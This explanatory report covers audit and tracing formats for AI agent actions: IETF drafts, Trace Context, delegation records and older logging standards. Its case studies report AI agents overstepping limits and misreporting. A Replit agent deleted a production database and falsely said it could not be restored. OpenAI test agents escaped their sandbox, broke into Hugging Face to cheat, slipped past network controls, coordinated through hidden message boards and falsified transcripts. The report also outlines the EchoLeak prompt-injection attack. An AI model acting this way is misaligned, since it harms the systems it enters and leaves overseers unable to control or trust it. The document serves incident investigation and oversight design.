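Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. They say a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties did agree on one, but they did not test those alternatives against their own system. The shop and its payment processor already have a contract, so they could name a transparency log in it.

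If an outside log contains only hashes, somebody still has to keep the records. The hash of a lost record proves that the record existed, but an investigator can't recover its contents from the hash.

### Entries that vanish by accident

Records can also go missing without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a ledger that several processes could write to at once. The ledger captured every step when events arrived one after another, but it lost 9.66% of its entries with two simultaneous writers, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were torn, and the software that read the ledger silently skipped malformed lines.

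Jing fixed the loss by adding a lock that lets only one process write at a time and by making each write wait until the data reaches the disk. No entries disappeared in five repetitions at each level, but a write took about 4.5 times as long. The figures come from one implementation on one Windows computer, so they don't predict the loss rate elsewhere. But they show that a ledger that loses entries in normal use can give perfect results in a test with a single writer.

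A hash chain might not reveal a lost entry. Two processes can read the same previous hash and each write the next entry. If one entry overwrites the other, the chain continues from the surviving entry and passes the check. If both survive, the chain splits and the check fails, even though nobody tampered with anything.

Emirdag requires each agent's records to enter the chain one at a time. Either the operator queues the records or the outside custodian numbers them, in which case every record has to wait for the custodian. Emirdag also argues that a gap in the numbers would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the capture software. That is true only for records that already had a number, because an attacker who drops an event before it is numbered leaves no gap.

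An auditor needs a second source, such as the payment processor's own list of refunds, to find events that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest another approach for future work, which is to run the gateway through which the agent calls its tools on hardware that can prove which software it is running. An auditor could then check that the shop had not modified the gateway, although an agent with another route to the payment system could still bypass it.

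### Five proposals for an audit record

Several groups have combined these techniques into proposed formats, but they disagree about who should be responsible for the record. Three of the proposals build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general design for signed statements and transparency logs. SCITT comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. One proposal is Emirdag's, and another, by Birkholz and colleagues, specifies a signature format that SCITT logs can accept. The third is *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), in which an "enforcement component", the software that checks an agent's actions against policy, produces the record.

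| Proposal | Who writes | Who signs | Who keeps | Main mandatory fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif: Agent Audit Trail | The agent, or preferably an independent component at higher trust levels | Optional: the agent or the independent component | Left open; recommends an append-only store run by someone other than the operator | Record, agent and session identifiers, agent version, time, action, outcome, trust level, whether written before or after the action, previous hash |
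| Birkholz and colleagues: Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | A recording tool | Optional; no particular party | Left open; recommends write-once storage | Format version, record and session identifiers, model and provider, list of entries; for a tool call, its name and input |
| Emirdag: SCITT execution profile | The operator's capture software | The operator | An independent custodian | Record, session, agent, operator and key identifiers, action type, times, outcome, hashes of input and output, tool calls, jurisdiction, policies (the list may be empty) |
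| Sato: Governance Audit Record | The enforcement component, when a session closes | The enforcement component | The operator's audit store; an outside log is mandatory only at the highest level | Session and mandate, times, reason for closing, declared intentions, human decisions, state changes, violations |
| Kainan and Hershman: Agentic Process Evidence | A runtime attached to the harness | The runtime | A registry | Outcome and its hash, process type, harness name and version, result, owner, start and end times |

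The two formats would leave different evidence of the £40 refund. Birkholz and colleagues require the input of each tool call, so the record would show the amount and order number in plain text, along with any personal data. They make timestamps on individual entries optional. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record and requires a hash of the parameters instead. In the draft's example, a £500 transfer, the amount is visible only because the record includes an optional field for the action's estimated cost. A converter could turn the first format into the second by hashing the input, but it couldn't turn the second into the first because the raw input isn't in the record.

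The Emirdag profile also records hashes, with optional written summaries. It requires one record for every "material action", which includes any transfer of value, so it rules out recording only a sample of payments. It also requires the custodian to reject any payment record without a redaction receipt, which assumes that every such record originally contained information that needed redacting.

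Kainan and Hershman start from the result of a process and work back to the sessions that produced it. Their main example is a software change, but they also include a support agent that handles a customer's order, much like the refund agent. The signed evidence would identify the case or its session log, give the result and name an accountable owner. The registry can store the full log, including prompts and tool arguments, under a hash that the evidence cites. But for support cases, an operator may leave out logs that contain another company's product secrets, and an investigator would then have only the signed summary.

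A check elsewhere, called a gate, can block the result if the evidence is missing, which gives the operator a reason to keep the recorder working. A gate that runs after the refund would be too late. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report using them in practice.

The audit proposals are only partly better at recording authority, which was missing from the OpenTelemetry example in Solozobov's pilot. Sato requires the identifier of the mandate under which the agent acted and a summary of any human decisions. Emirdag's profile makes the agent's permissions optional at the minimum level and allows the mandatory list of policies to be empty. Sharif also makes the policy reference optional. A shop could conform to either of those last two drafts and still leave an auditor unable to tell who had allowed the agent to issue refunds.

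Independence has a similar weakness. Emirdag says the guarantees are void if one company is both operator and custodian, and that a separate operator and custodian could still collude to falsify records. Sato requires an outside log only where special hardware already protects the signing key. At the lowest level, where the shop's own application manages the key, Sato only recommends one, although that is where an auditor would need it most.

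These formats can be used alongside OpenTelemetry. Emirdag's record has an optional field for an OpenTelemetry `trace_id`, so a shop could keep ordinary traces for its developers and a small signed record for each payment. This weakens the argument that a debugging standard must also limit what can be audited. The link is useful only if the shop kept the trace, which is another reason to keep traces for all payments rather than a sample.

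### What an Internet-Draft is worth

All of these proposals except JFrog's are Internet-Drafts, which are IETF working documents. Anyone may submit one, and an individual draft has no endorsement from the IETF. Three of the four are labelled "Standards Track", which is the status their authors hope for. The IETF listed the first version of Sharif's draft, from March, as an individual document with no assigned publication stream and no responsible area director, the official who would steer it towards approval.

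A draft is valid for at most six months unless its author replaces it. Sharif's second version, from August, runs until 19 February 2027. The February draft by Birkholz and colleagues expired on 29 August 2026, Emirdag's April draft on 15 October, and Sato's May draft on 24 November. Anyone can still use a format after its draft expires, but a company that advertises logs "based on an IETF draft" may be referring to a text that its author has abandoned or rewritten.

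A log written entirely after the event could conform to Sharif's first version without giving any evidence that a policy check had ever stopped an action. Developers who had built on that version pointed out the gap. The second version requires a field in every record showing whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, and it requires denials to be recorded before the action would have run. Old records without that field don't conform. Sharif could make this change within five months because the format was still a draft with few obligations attached.

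## Joining several companies' records to explain one incident

Each of those drafts protects one party's record of what happened. The shop, the model vendor and the payment processor each hold their own record of the refund, and an investigator who has all three must still show that they describe the same £40 transaction. Such records are usually linked by an identifier that each company passes to the next.

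### The Trace Context header

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, defines such an identifier in its Trace Context standard. When the shop's harness calls the payment processor over HTTP, it adds a header named `traceparent`. With the identifiers from the refund trace, the header looks like this:

```
traceparent: 00-4f1d8a0c6be27395d1a04e7b92c3f658-e2a95d10f37b8c42-01
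```

Hyphens separate its four parts. `00` is the version of the header's format. The next 32 characters are the `trace_id`, which stays the same from company to company. The 16 after that identify the span that made the call, here the shop's payment span. The final `01` is a flag meaning the caller may have recorded this trace. An optional second header, `tracestate`, can carry details specific to each company's tracing system.

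The processor keeps the `trace_id` and opens its own span with the shop's span as the parent. If the processor then calls a bank, it puts its span's identifier in the header. An investigator can use the identifiers to reconstruct the order of the calls, from shop to processor to bank, even if the three companies' clocks differ.

The chain can break in several ways. If the processor doesn't pass on the header, the bank starts a new trace, and the refund is split between two traces that each look complete. If the processor forwards the header unchanged but records nothing, the bank's span has the shop's span as its direct parent, and the trace doesn't show the processor at all.

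The processor may also deliberately restart the trace with a new `trace_id`. The standard allows this, and it is a sensible precaution because the header is unsigned, so anyone can send an identifier copied from somebody else's trace. A careful processor would record the old identifier in a span link before restarting. Without that link, the shop's trace ends at the payment span, as it would if the processor had no tracing.

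The investigator can then fall back on ordinary business data. A processor normally returns a payment reference with each refund, and both companies keep it for their accounts whether or not they sampled the trace. For a single payment, this reference may work better than a `trace_id`. But it is in the tool's result, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default, so the investigator may have to get it from the shop's accounts.

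### Passing the identifier through MCP

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, where an HTTP header isn't always available. An MCP server can run as a local program that exchanges messages with the harness through standard input and output, which have no headers. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP therefore put the same value inside the message, in a field called `_meta`:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
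  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order": "K-1182", "amount_gbp": 40},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent":
        "00-4f1d8a0c6be27395d1a04e7b92c3f658-e2a95d10f37b8c42-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The MCP server has to read the value from `_meta`, open its own span, and write a new `traceparent` header when it calls the payment processor over HTTP. A server that doesn't read `_meta` will still issue the refund correctly, so nobody has a reason to notice the broken trace until someone tries to follow it.

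### Who delegated what to whom

An unbroken trace shows which program called which, but the header has no field for the person who requested the work or the limits they set. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. All three companies might hold spans with the same `trace_id`, but the user couldn't tell from those identifiers which agent was at fault, and so whom to ask for a refund.

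Their proposal, an individual Internet-Draft from September, defines four kinds of record. Interaction records contain what the user asked for and approved. Action records describe what happened at the point where a tool or service took effect. Delegation records show one party giving authority to another, and authorisation transition records show permissions changing, for example when somebody approves a larger refund.

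Suppose the shop's refund agent hands the payment to a second agent. In the draft's layout, with invented values, the delegation record might be:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-31",
  "trace_id": "4f1d8a0c6be27395d1a04e7b92c3f658",
  "parent_id": "act-30",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-30T10:14:03Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": {"type": "agent", "id": "refund_helper"},
  "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "payment_helper"},
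  "scope": ["refund.create"],
  "constraints": {
    "expires_at": "2026-11-30T10:30:00Z",
    "max_amount_gbp": 50
  }
}
```

The draft's own example has only an expiry time under `constraints`, and the limit on the amount is added here. This record shows that `refund_helper` passed on the power to refund up to £50. To check whether it had that power, an auditor would follow the chain of earlier records back to a person at the shop. If a member of staff raised the limit during the run, a transition record would show the old state, the new state, and who made the change.

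The draft suggests several ways to carry this information between companies. One is a set of new HTTP headers, such as `Audit-Actor`, `Audit-On-Behalf-Of` and `Audit-Delegation-Chain`. Another is a section inside the access token, the credential an agent presents to a service. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider Trace Context a possible basis, but say it needs extending to cover identity, delegation and authorisation. They leave open how the new headers would relate to Trace Context and OpenTelemetry. All the field names are placeholders.

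Each party would record its own actions, and a service would record the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. The payment processor's record could then contradict a false record from the shop. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

It also creates privacy risks. A delegation chain that crosses company boundaries reveals who took part earlier and roughly how large the workflow is, and a shared identifier lets services track a customer from one to the next. The draft suggests that a company could replace the chain with an opaque identifier at its boundary. Investigators would then need help from whoever can decode the identifier, so they would have to ask for access again even though every company had followed the standard.

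### Two incidents inside one company's systems

Many incidents don't involve joining records across companies. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent run by the software-building platform Replit deleted the production database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. Lemkin had a record of his conversation with the agent and posted parts of it online. Replit had the records of what ran on its servers.

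The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but a rollback worked. The conversation was therefore unreliable on one of the most important facts in the case, the state of the data after the deletion, which had to be checked in Replit's own systems. Converting the conversation to a standard format would have preserved the agent's false statement without adding any information about the database.

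EchoLeak, also from 2025, was an attack in which an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak sensitive information. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs, who demonstrated the attack, knew what they had sent and what came back, but Microsoft held the records of the steps between. Because Microsoft ran both the assistant and the mail service, a header for passing identifiers between companies would have made little difference.

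Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak as an example of how an attacker can exploit an agent with more tool access than it needs. Testing that explanation would require records of Copilot's permissions at the time and of what it retrieved. An outside investigator would have to ask Microsoft for both, in whatever format it kept them.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found they had the same incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. Each company had records of one side of the intrusion, and for several days neither knew that the other's records concerned the same event.

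Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the intruder's activity. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from this log in hours. It concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model the system used. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

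OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how its investigation became linked to Hugging Face's. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to files that its agents had stored in an account at another company. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server running Artifactory, software that stores and supplies packages for programmers.

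Two credentials, an account and a hostname were therefore enough to connect the cases on the day the companies compared notes, without a common trace format. The delay came earlier, while neither company had a reason to ask the other the right question.

A shared `trace_id` probably wouldn't have shortened it. Trace Context depends on each program passing the header on, and an intruder has no reason to do so. A company could have its outbound network controls add the header to every request, but the agents got around OpenAI's controls by exploiting Artifactory. They also sent some requests through a public web page screenshot service and read the data from the returned image. They controlled the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face by leaving commands in a public dataset, which a script on those machines checked every five seconds. The agents didn't directly call the machine whose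 data they wanted in either case, so a header on the original request would not normally have reached it.

Agents were also hard to identify in OpenAI's internal records. Many of its research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. A delegation record would have helped if it had given each agent its own identity.

The draft's delegation records would have missed much of the actual delegation, because they are for authority that somebody legitimately holds and passes on. The agents assigned one another work without anyone's authority, on an improvised message board hidden in Artifactory's folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating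 agent. The investigators could work this out because the agents had put names in their messages.

Kainan and Hershman, whose employer JFrog makes Artifactory, use the incident to argue for their own proposal. Their session log has a list of "affected entities", such as a code change. The OpenAI agents opened a draft code change in a private Hugging Face repository, and if OpenAI's logs had listed it, the two companies would have had another identifier in common. But the list is optional, and the recorder would have had to detect a change that the agents made in another company's system using stolen credentials.

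Some of the delay involved only OpenAI's own records, which were in a format the company could read but had not been put together. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test that was using Artifactory in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board's significance.

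### Three visits to OpenAI's records

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shortly before the investigation began, Greenblatt was still asking for information as an outsider. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that he had posted 13 points for OpenAI to explain. The article also listed facts that, according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI had not disclosed, including which models took part and what their task was. OpenAI's test records would have contained the answers.

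OpenAI then let the three investigators work on its premises for six days over three visits. Their findings changed as they received more data.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not known at the time | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | About 30% | Approximate times and main types of message; unsure how well the agents had coordinated |
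| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Over 90% | Order of events, authors of most messages, and tampering with tool records |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Most of the larger set came from a simple search for transcripts that mentioned the message board. All the transcripts contained the models' full reasoning, and the investigators could read them from the start, so the format didn't prevent them from understanding what they had. After the second visit, they warned in a draft that they might be missing important events. They didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the transcripts.

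The transcripts' format did slow the investigators in one respect, because it gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the limits on time and computing power. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the other times from the actions in between.

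They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test is less informative about long stretches without any. Recording each tool call as an ordinary OpenTelemetry span would have captured its start and end times and made the estimates unnecessary.

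They also had to join two sets of records from the same company, the message board and the transcripts. They took 100 random messages and had AI agents search the transcripts for the point where each one was written. The agents found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, they found the likely agent or script but not the action, often because the transcript ended too early or had lost part of its content in a system reset. One message remained unexplained. An identifier shared by both sets of records would have made the search much quicker, but it could not have restored the missing parts of the transcripts.

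At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain tool results that an agent had falsified. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These accounts could both be true if the investigators received a different log from the one the graders and monitors used, but neither report establishes whether they did. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

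A record made outside the agent's reach would be the best protection, which is one reason for the draft's rule that a service should record requests as they arrive at its boundary. In this incident, the recorder and the monitoring tools were close to the systems under attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

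### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and the later intrusion into its systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues reported that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

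METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three investigators wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their findings. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun any of its decisions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the new details of the incident "scary" and the limits on the investigation "terrifying".

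The criticism is fair for oversight in general, since OpenAI could have refused access. Still, the arrangement shows what good access can achieve without a standard. In under three weeks, three people went from a selected set of transcripts to nearly the whole record, which no public format or converter could have given them. But both of their main sources came from OpenAI, so they did not test how hard it is to merge Hugging Face's 17,000 events with OpenAI's transcripts, action by action. A common format would help more with that than with connecting the two cases.

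Access has since widened somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. He welcomes this as a voluntary step with credible partners, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

### Anthropic's disclosures and METR's review

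Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. Axios notes that Meta reported similar behaviour by its models.

Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The companies whose systems the models entered may have server logs that show the effects. But concealment depends partly on a model's actions and reasoning at the time, and for those a reader has to rely on Anthropic's selection and interpretation of its own records. UK government testers, who reported a separate case, were in a better position than most outsiders because whoever runs a test normally holds the log.

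METR's October review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows how access to withheld material can change what outsiders conclude. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

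Someone who read only the published report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, and a better trace format would not have corrected that. This is good evidence that withheld material can change an outsider's conclusion, but weaker evidence about format, because METR reviewed one company's safety case and did not have to reconcile several companies' logs.

### When one team writes every log

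Comparing models from several vendors is much easier in testing. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework, can run models from many companies and writes its logs in one format. A log contains the task, the model and its settings, the messages and tool calls in each attempt, and the score. If a researcher gives the same 100 refund tasks to models from five vendors, one program can search all 500 transcripts for refunds made without an identity check.

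This didn't require the vendors to agree on a trace format, because the researcher's own software ran the tasks and wrote the logs. The researcher therefore also controls who can read them. An investigator looking into a shop's refund agent has neither advantage, because the agent has already run on somebody else's software. Inspect's format also can't supply what a vendor withholds, such as the full reasoning when the vendor returns only a summary. The investigators at OpenAI could read the reasoning in full. OpenAI's incident also took place during testing, but outsiders couldn't read its logs until the company chose to share them.

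Once researchers have the logs, the amount of text becomes a problem. Many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and ran twelve searches across the full set for behaviour such as deceiving people or evading security checks. An earlier search for deception missed the falsified tool results. The investigators found some of them in follow-up analysis, then added a search specifically for transcript tampering, which found many more.

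The AI readers made other mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators found no case of the model lying about the transcripts but were not confident they would have noticed. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have covered the material in six days.

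Hugging Face owned its log and could read the format, but it couldn't analyse the log with the commercial models it tried first. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers.

### Public incident databases

Comparing many incidents requires a place to collect them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the Hugging Face case as incident 1604. The entry gives 11 July 2026 as the date and links to 12 reports, including statements from the companies. It lists OpenAI among the alleged developers and deployers, and OpenAI and Hugging Face as the parties harmed. It also lists several AI systems as implicated.

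These fields let researchers count incidents by company or year and find the original accounts. They don't let them compare causes, such as how often an agent misread a correct tool result. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting to such databases is voluntary, so the entries usually lack sensitive material such as a model's chain of thought.

A shared format would matter more here than in any of the individual cases. The investigators at OpenAI could spend six days learning how one company's records worked, but nobody can do that for each of a thousand incidents. To count failures across submitted traces, a database would need common fields for the model's version, the tool calls and any approval. But companies now have little reason to submit traces, and a trace with its sensitive content removed may no longer show what caused the incident.

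## Earlier contests over logging and tracing formats

A database of a thousand agent incidents would need common fields, and companies have tried several times before to agree on these for logs and traces. In one case, two rival projects merged. In another, a stricter standard has existed for 17 years alongside the loose practice its author hoped to replace.

### OpenTracing and OpenCensus

OpenTelemetry came out of a contest between OpenTracing and OpenCensus. OpenTracing, which Packt's *Understanding the history of OpenTelemetry* dates to 2016, was an interface that let developers write tracing calls once and use them with any compatible tracing system. OpenCensus came from Google and supplied working libraries for both metrics and traces. Google's *OpenTelemetry* (2019) names Microsoft, Dynatrace, Omnition and Postmates as other companies making major investments in OpenCensus.

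Developers of shared software, such as database clients, had to either support only OpenTracing or OpenCensus and lose the other's users, or do the work twice to support both. Sigelman, who had co-created OpenTracing, and McLean, who managed OpenCensus at Google, wrote in *A brief history of OpenTelemetry (So Far)* (2019) that the biggest problem with either project was that there were two of them.

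The contest ended when the leaders of both projects agreed to move their users to a single new one, not because either project won on technical merit. The new project's first committees had members from Google, LightStep, Microsoft and Uber. Rather than start again from scratch, the leaders promised bridges, software that lets code written for the old projects work with the new one.

The agreement to merge OpenTracing and OpenCensus came quickly, but the migration was slow. Flanders (2019), in *OpenTelemetry Overview & Backwards Compatibility of OpenTracing + OpenCensus*, listed backwards compatibility three times among the year's goals, along with a two-year compatibility guarantee and the retirement of both old projects in November 2019. OpenTelemetry's *Sunsetting OpenCensus* (2023) set 31 July 2023 as the date for archiving the OpenCensus code, apart from one Python repository. This was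 44 months behind schedule, even though the people in charge of OpenCensus wanted to close it.

The merged project recorded the timing and structure of requests, and according to *OpenTelemetry and the Future of Monitoring Instrumentation* (2020) it soon expanded to cover metrics and logs. It did not record who had authorised an operation or protect records against later editing. Neither older project had done so, and Sigelman and McLean said openly that they put consolidation ahead of new features. The conventions for generative AI started from that base.

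### Syslog

Graylog's *Syslog Protocol*, a guide from a log management company, traces syslog to the 1980s, when Eric Allman developed it as part of the mail program Sendmail. Makers of operating systems, routers and printers adopted it but implemented it differently. *The BSD syslog Protocol* (Lonvick, 2001) later documented what these systems were sending.

Syslog, as Lonvick described it, has few requirements. A receiver must treat any packet that arrives at the syslog port as a syslog message, whatever it contains. The sender gets no acknowledgement, and a device can start sending before anyone has installed a receiver. Lonvick wrote that this simplicity had greatly helped syslog spread.

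Gerhards (2009), in *The Syslog Protocol*, supplied the stricter standard. Research for it found that existing systems agreed on only one thing, a number in angle brackets at the start of each message that encodes its source and severity. The two lines below show how a program might report the £40 refund in the older style and in the newer one, with invented values:

```
<134>Nov 30 10:14:03 shop1 refunds: sent 40 for K-1182

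<134>1 2026-11-30T10:14:03.4Z shop1 refunds 812 SENT
    [refund@32473 order="K-1182" amount_gbp="40"] Refund sent
```

The second message (a single line in practice) adds the year, the time zone and named fields. The named fields let a program find the amount without knowing how the shop's developer words the message. Gerhards also requires every implementation to support encrypted transport.

He kept the number in angle brackets so that older software could still sort the new messages, and he gave advice on converting between the styles. The old style has no year or time zone, so converting to it drops both, and converting from it means adding the current year and perhaps the time zone of the converting machine. If a router logs a failed login one second before midnight on 31 December 2026 and the converter receives it two seconds later, the converted message will be dated 31 December 2027.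 Dynatrace's sample configuration relies on a similar assumption about which model answered.

The 2009 standard formally replaced the 2001 description, but both formats remain in use. Graylog's guide explains both. rsyslog's *RFC 3164*, named after the 2001 document, emphasizes that the document only described existing practice and that some systems don't match even that description. Adiscon, the company Gerhards worked for when he wrote the standard, includes settings in its products to handle these variations. These guides don't give the share of equipment that uses each format. The older one probably lasted because it was good enough for an administrator reading messages by eye, and replacing it meant installing new software on every device.

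Even the stricter standard omits much that an investigator would want. It does not provide for acknowledging delivery or define a storage format, and it leaves signatures to other specifications. Gerhards had a practical reason for not requiring reliable delivery. If a program must wait for the receiver to accept each message, a full or broken receiver can halt the whole machine. A shop would face the same trade-off if its agent could not issue a refund until an outside custodian had stored the record.

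### CEF, LEEF and Common Event Expression

Security teams collect events from firewalls, servers and many other products, often over syslog. The companies that sold the collecting software wrote their own formats for the message contents. ArcSight's Common Event Format (CEF) and IBM's Log Event Extended Format (LEEF) both put a short header in front of a list of names and values. They differ in details such as the name for a connection's source port, which is `spt` in CEF and `srcPort` in LEEF.

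Neither format replaced the other, and many makers of security equipment supported both. The formats record what a device detected, when, and which machines and users were involved. CEF puts much of the remaining information in numbered custom fields such as `cs1`, which one vendor may use for a policy's name and another for a file's name.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, tried to replace such formats with a neutral one called Common Event Expression (CEE). A schedule MITRE posted in June 2009 put firewalls first, then intrusion detection systems, then audit and operating system logs. Progress was slow. MITRE's *CEE Discussion List* shows a vote, around the time of the first 1.0 beta, on whether field names should be flat or hierarchical, roughly the choice between `src_port` and `src.port`. The list also records a change of leadership and a discussion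 of how many projects supported the format.

According to the project's archived home page, *Common Event Expression*, MITRE stopped all work because its government sponsor had changed priorities and stopped funding it. The notice doesn't date that decision, but MITRE last updated the page in November 2014, more than five years after the schedule. MITRE offered the specifications and the rights to them to anyone willing to continue the work.

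MITRE stopped because it lost funding. No company took over the work, perhaps partly because of the design. The drafts described more than one way to encode an event but required none of them, and they set requirements for transport without defining a protocol. Two products could both have followed the drafts and still been unable to exchange events. A more important reason was probably that few customers depended on a product built around the format, so few vendors stood to lose anything when it ended.

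### Elastic Common Schema and OCSF

In 2019 the search company Elastic published the Elastic Common Schema, a set of field names for data in its own products, along with software that filled in the fields. Its customers could benefit immediately, but competitors had little reason to adopt a rival's names. In 2023 Elastic and OpenTelemetry agreed to merge the schema into OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions.

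The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) included competing companies from the start. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* dates its announcement by Amazon and Splunk to August 2022, with companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare taking part. The project built on a schema that Symantec had already developed and contributed. According to Bly (2024), in *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Joins the Linux Foundation*, version 1.0.0 followed in September 2023, and by November 2024 the project had more than 900 contributors from 200 organizations. Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Takes Flight with v1 Schema Release* names two Amazon products, Security Lake and AppFabric, built on the schema within its first year.

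Common Event Expression had a neutral host from the start, while OCSF had none until it joined the Linux Foundation, more than two years after its launch. Neither standard required a particular encoding, and OCSF describes itself as independent of storage format and of how data is collected. The difference was that Amazon had a product to sell, Security Lake, which stores events in one particular file format. Its customers therefore had a complete system even though the OCSF schema defined only what the data meant.

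OCSF hasn't ended translation between formats. Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF* shows that in November 2025 Google was still adding to a parser that converts OCSF events into Google's own data model.

Formal recognition has been much slower than adoption. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that publishes technical standards, has had a draft based on the same Symantec work since September 2019, three years before OCSF's launch. In February 2026, ITU's *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* (2019) still listed the draft as "under study", with low priority. The next month, AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reported that member states had backed the schema and that ratification was due by June.

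ITU's security group neither approved the OCSF text at its June meeting nor moved it towards approval, though it approved ten other recommendations and advanced 28 more (ITU, 2026). In August Russia submitted a paper that ITU (2026) lists as concerning "critical issues" in the draft. The United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision, which according to ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) would fix the catalogue of event types and bring the text into line with OCSF 1.9.0. Meanwhile, Amazon and Splunk had been selling products that use the schema for years.

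OCSF now also covers agents. AWS reports that version 1.8.0, from March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, which is a set of fields that can be added to existing event types. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a third-party rendering of the schema, gives the model's name and token counts as examples of these fields. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, records an agent's tool use as a kind of "API Activity", OCSF's existing event type for one program calling another.

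This way of describing an agent has an advantage over the OpenTelemetry tool span. Security analysts want to know who did something, so OCSF's API events identify an actor, and the actor's description can include authorisation decisions and the policies behind them. The shop could record there that its refund agent was allowed to spend up to £50, but the field is optional, so it might not. AWS reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have started to work together, which could bring such fields closer to ordinary agent traces.

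### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft-hosted email

In May 2023 hackers began reading email that Microsoft hosted for the US government. They had stolen a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the forged tokens open government and business mailboxes too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, links the hackers to the Chinese government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

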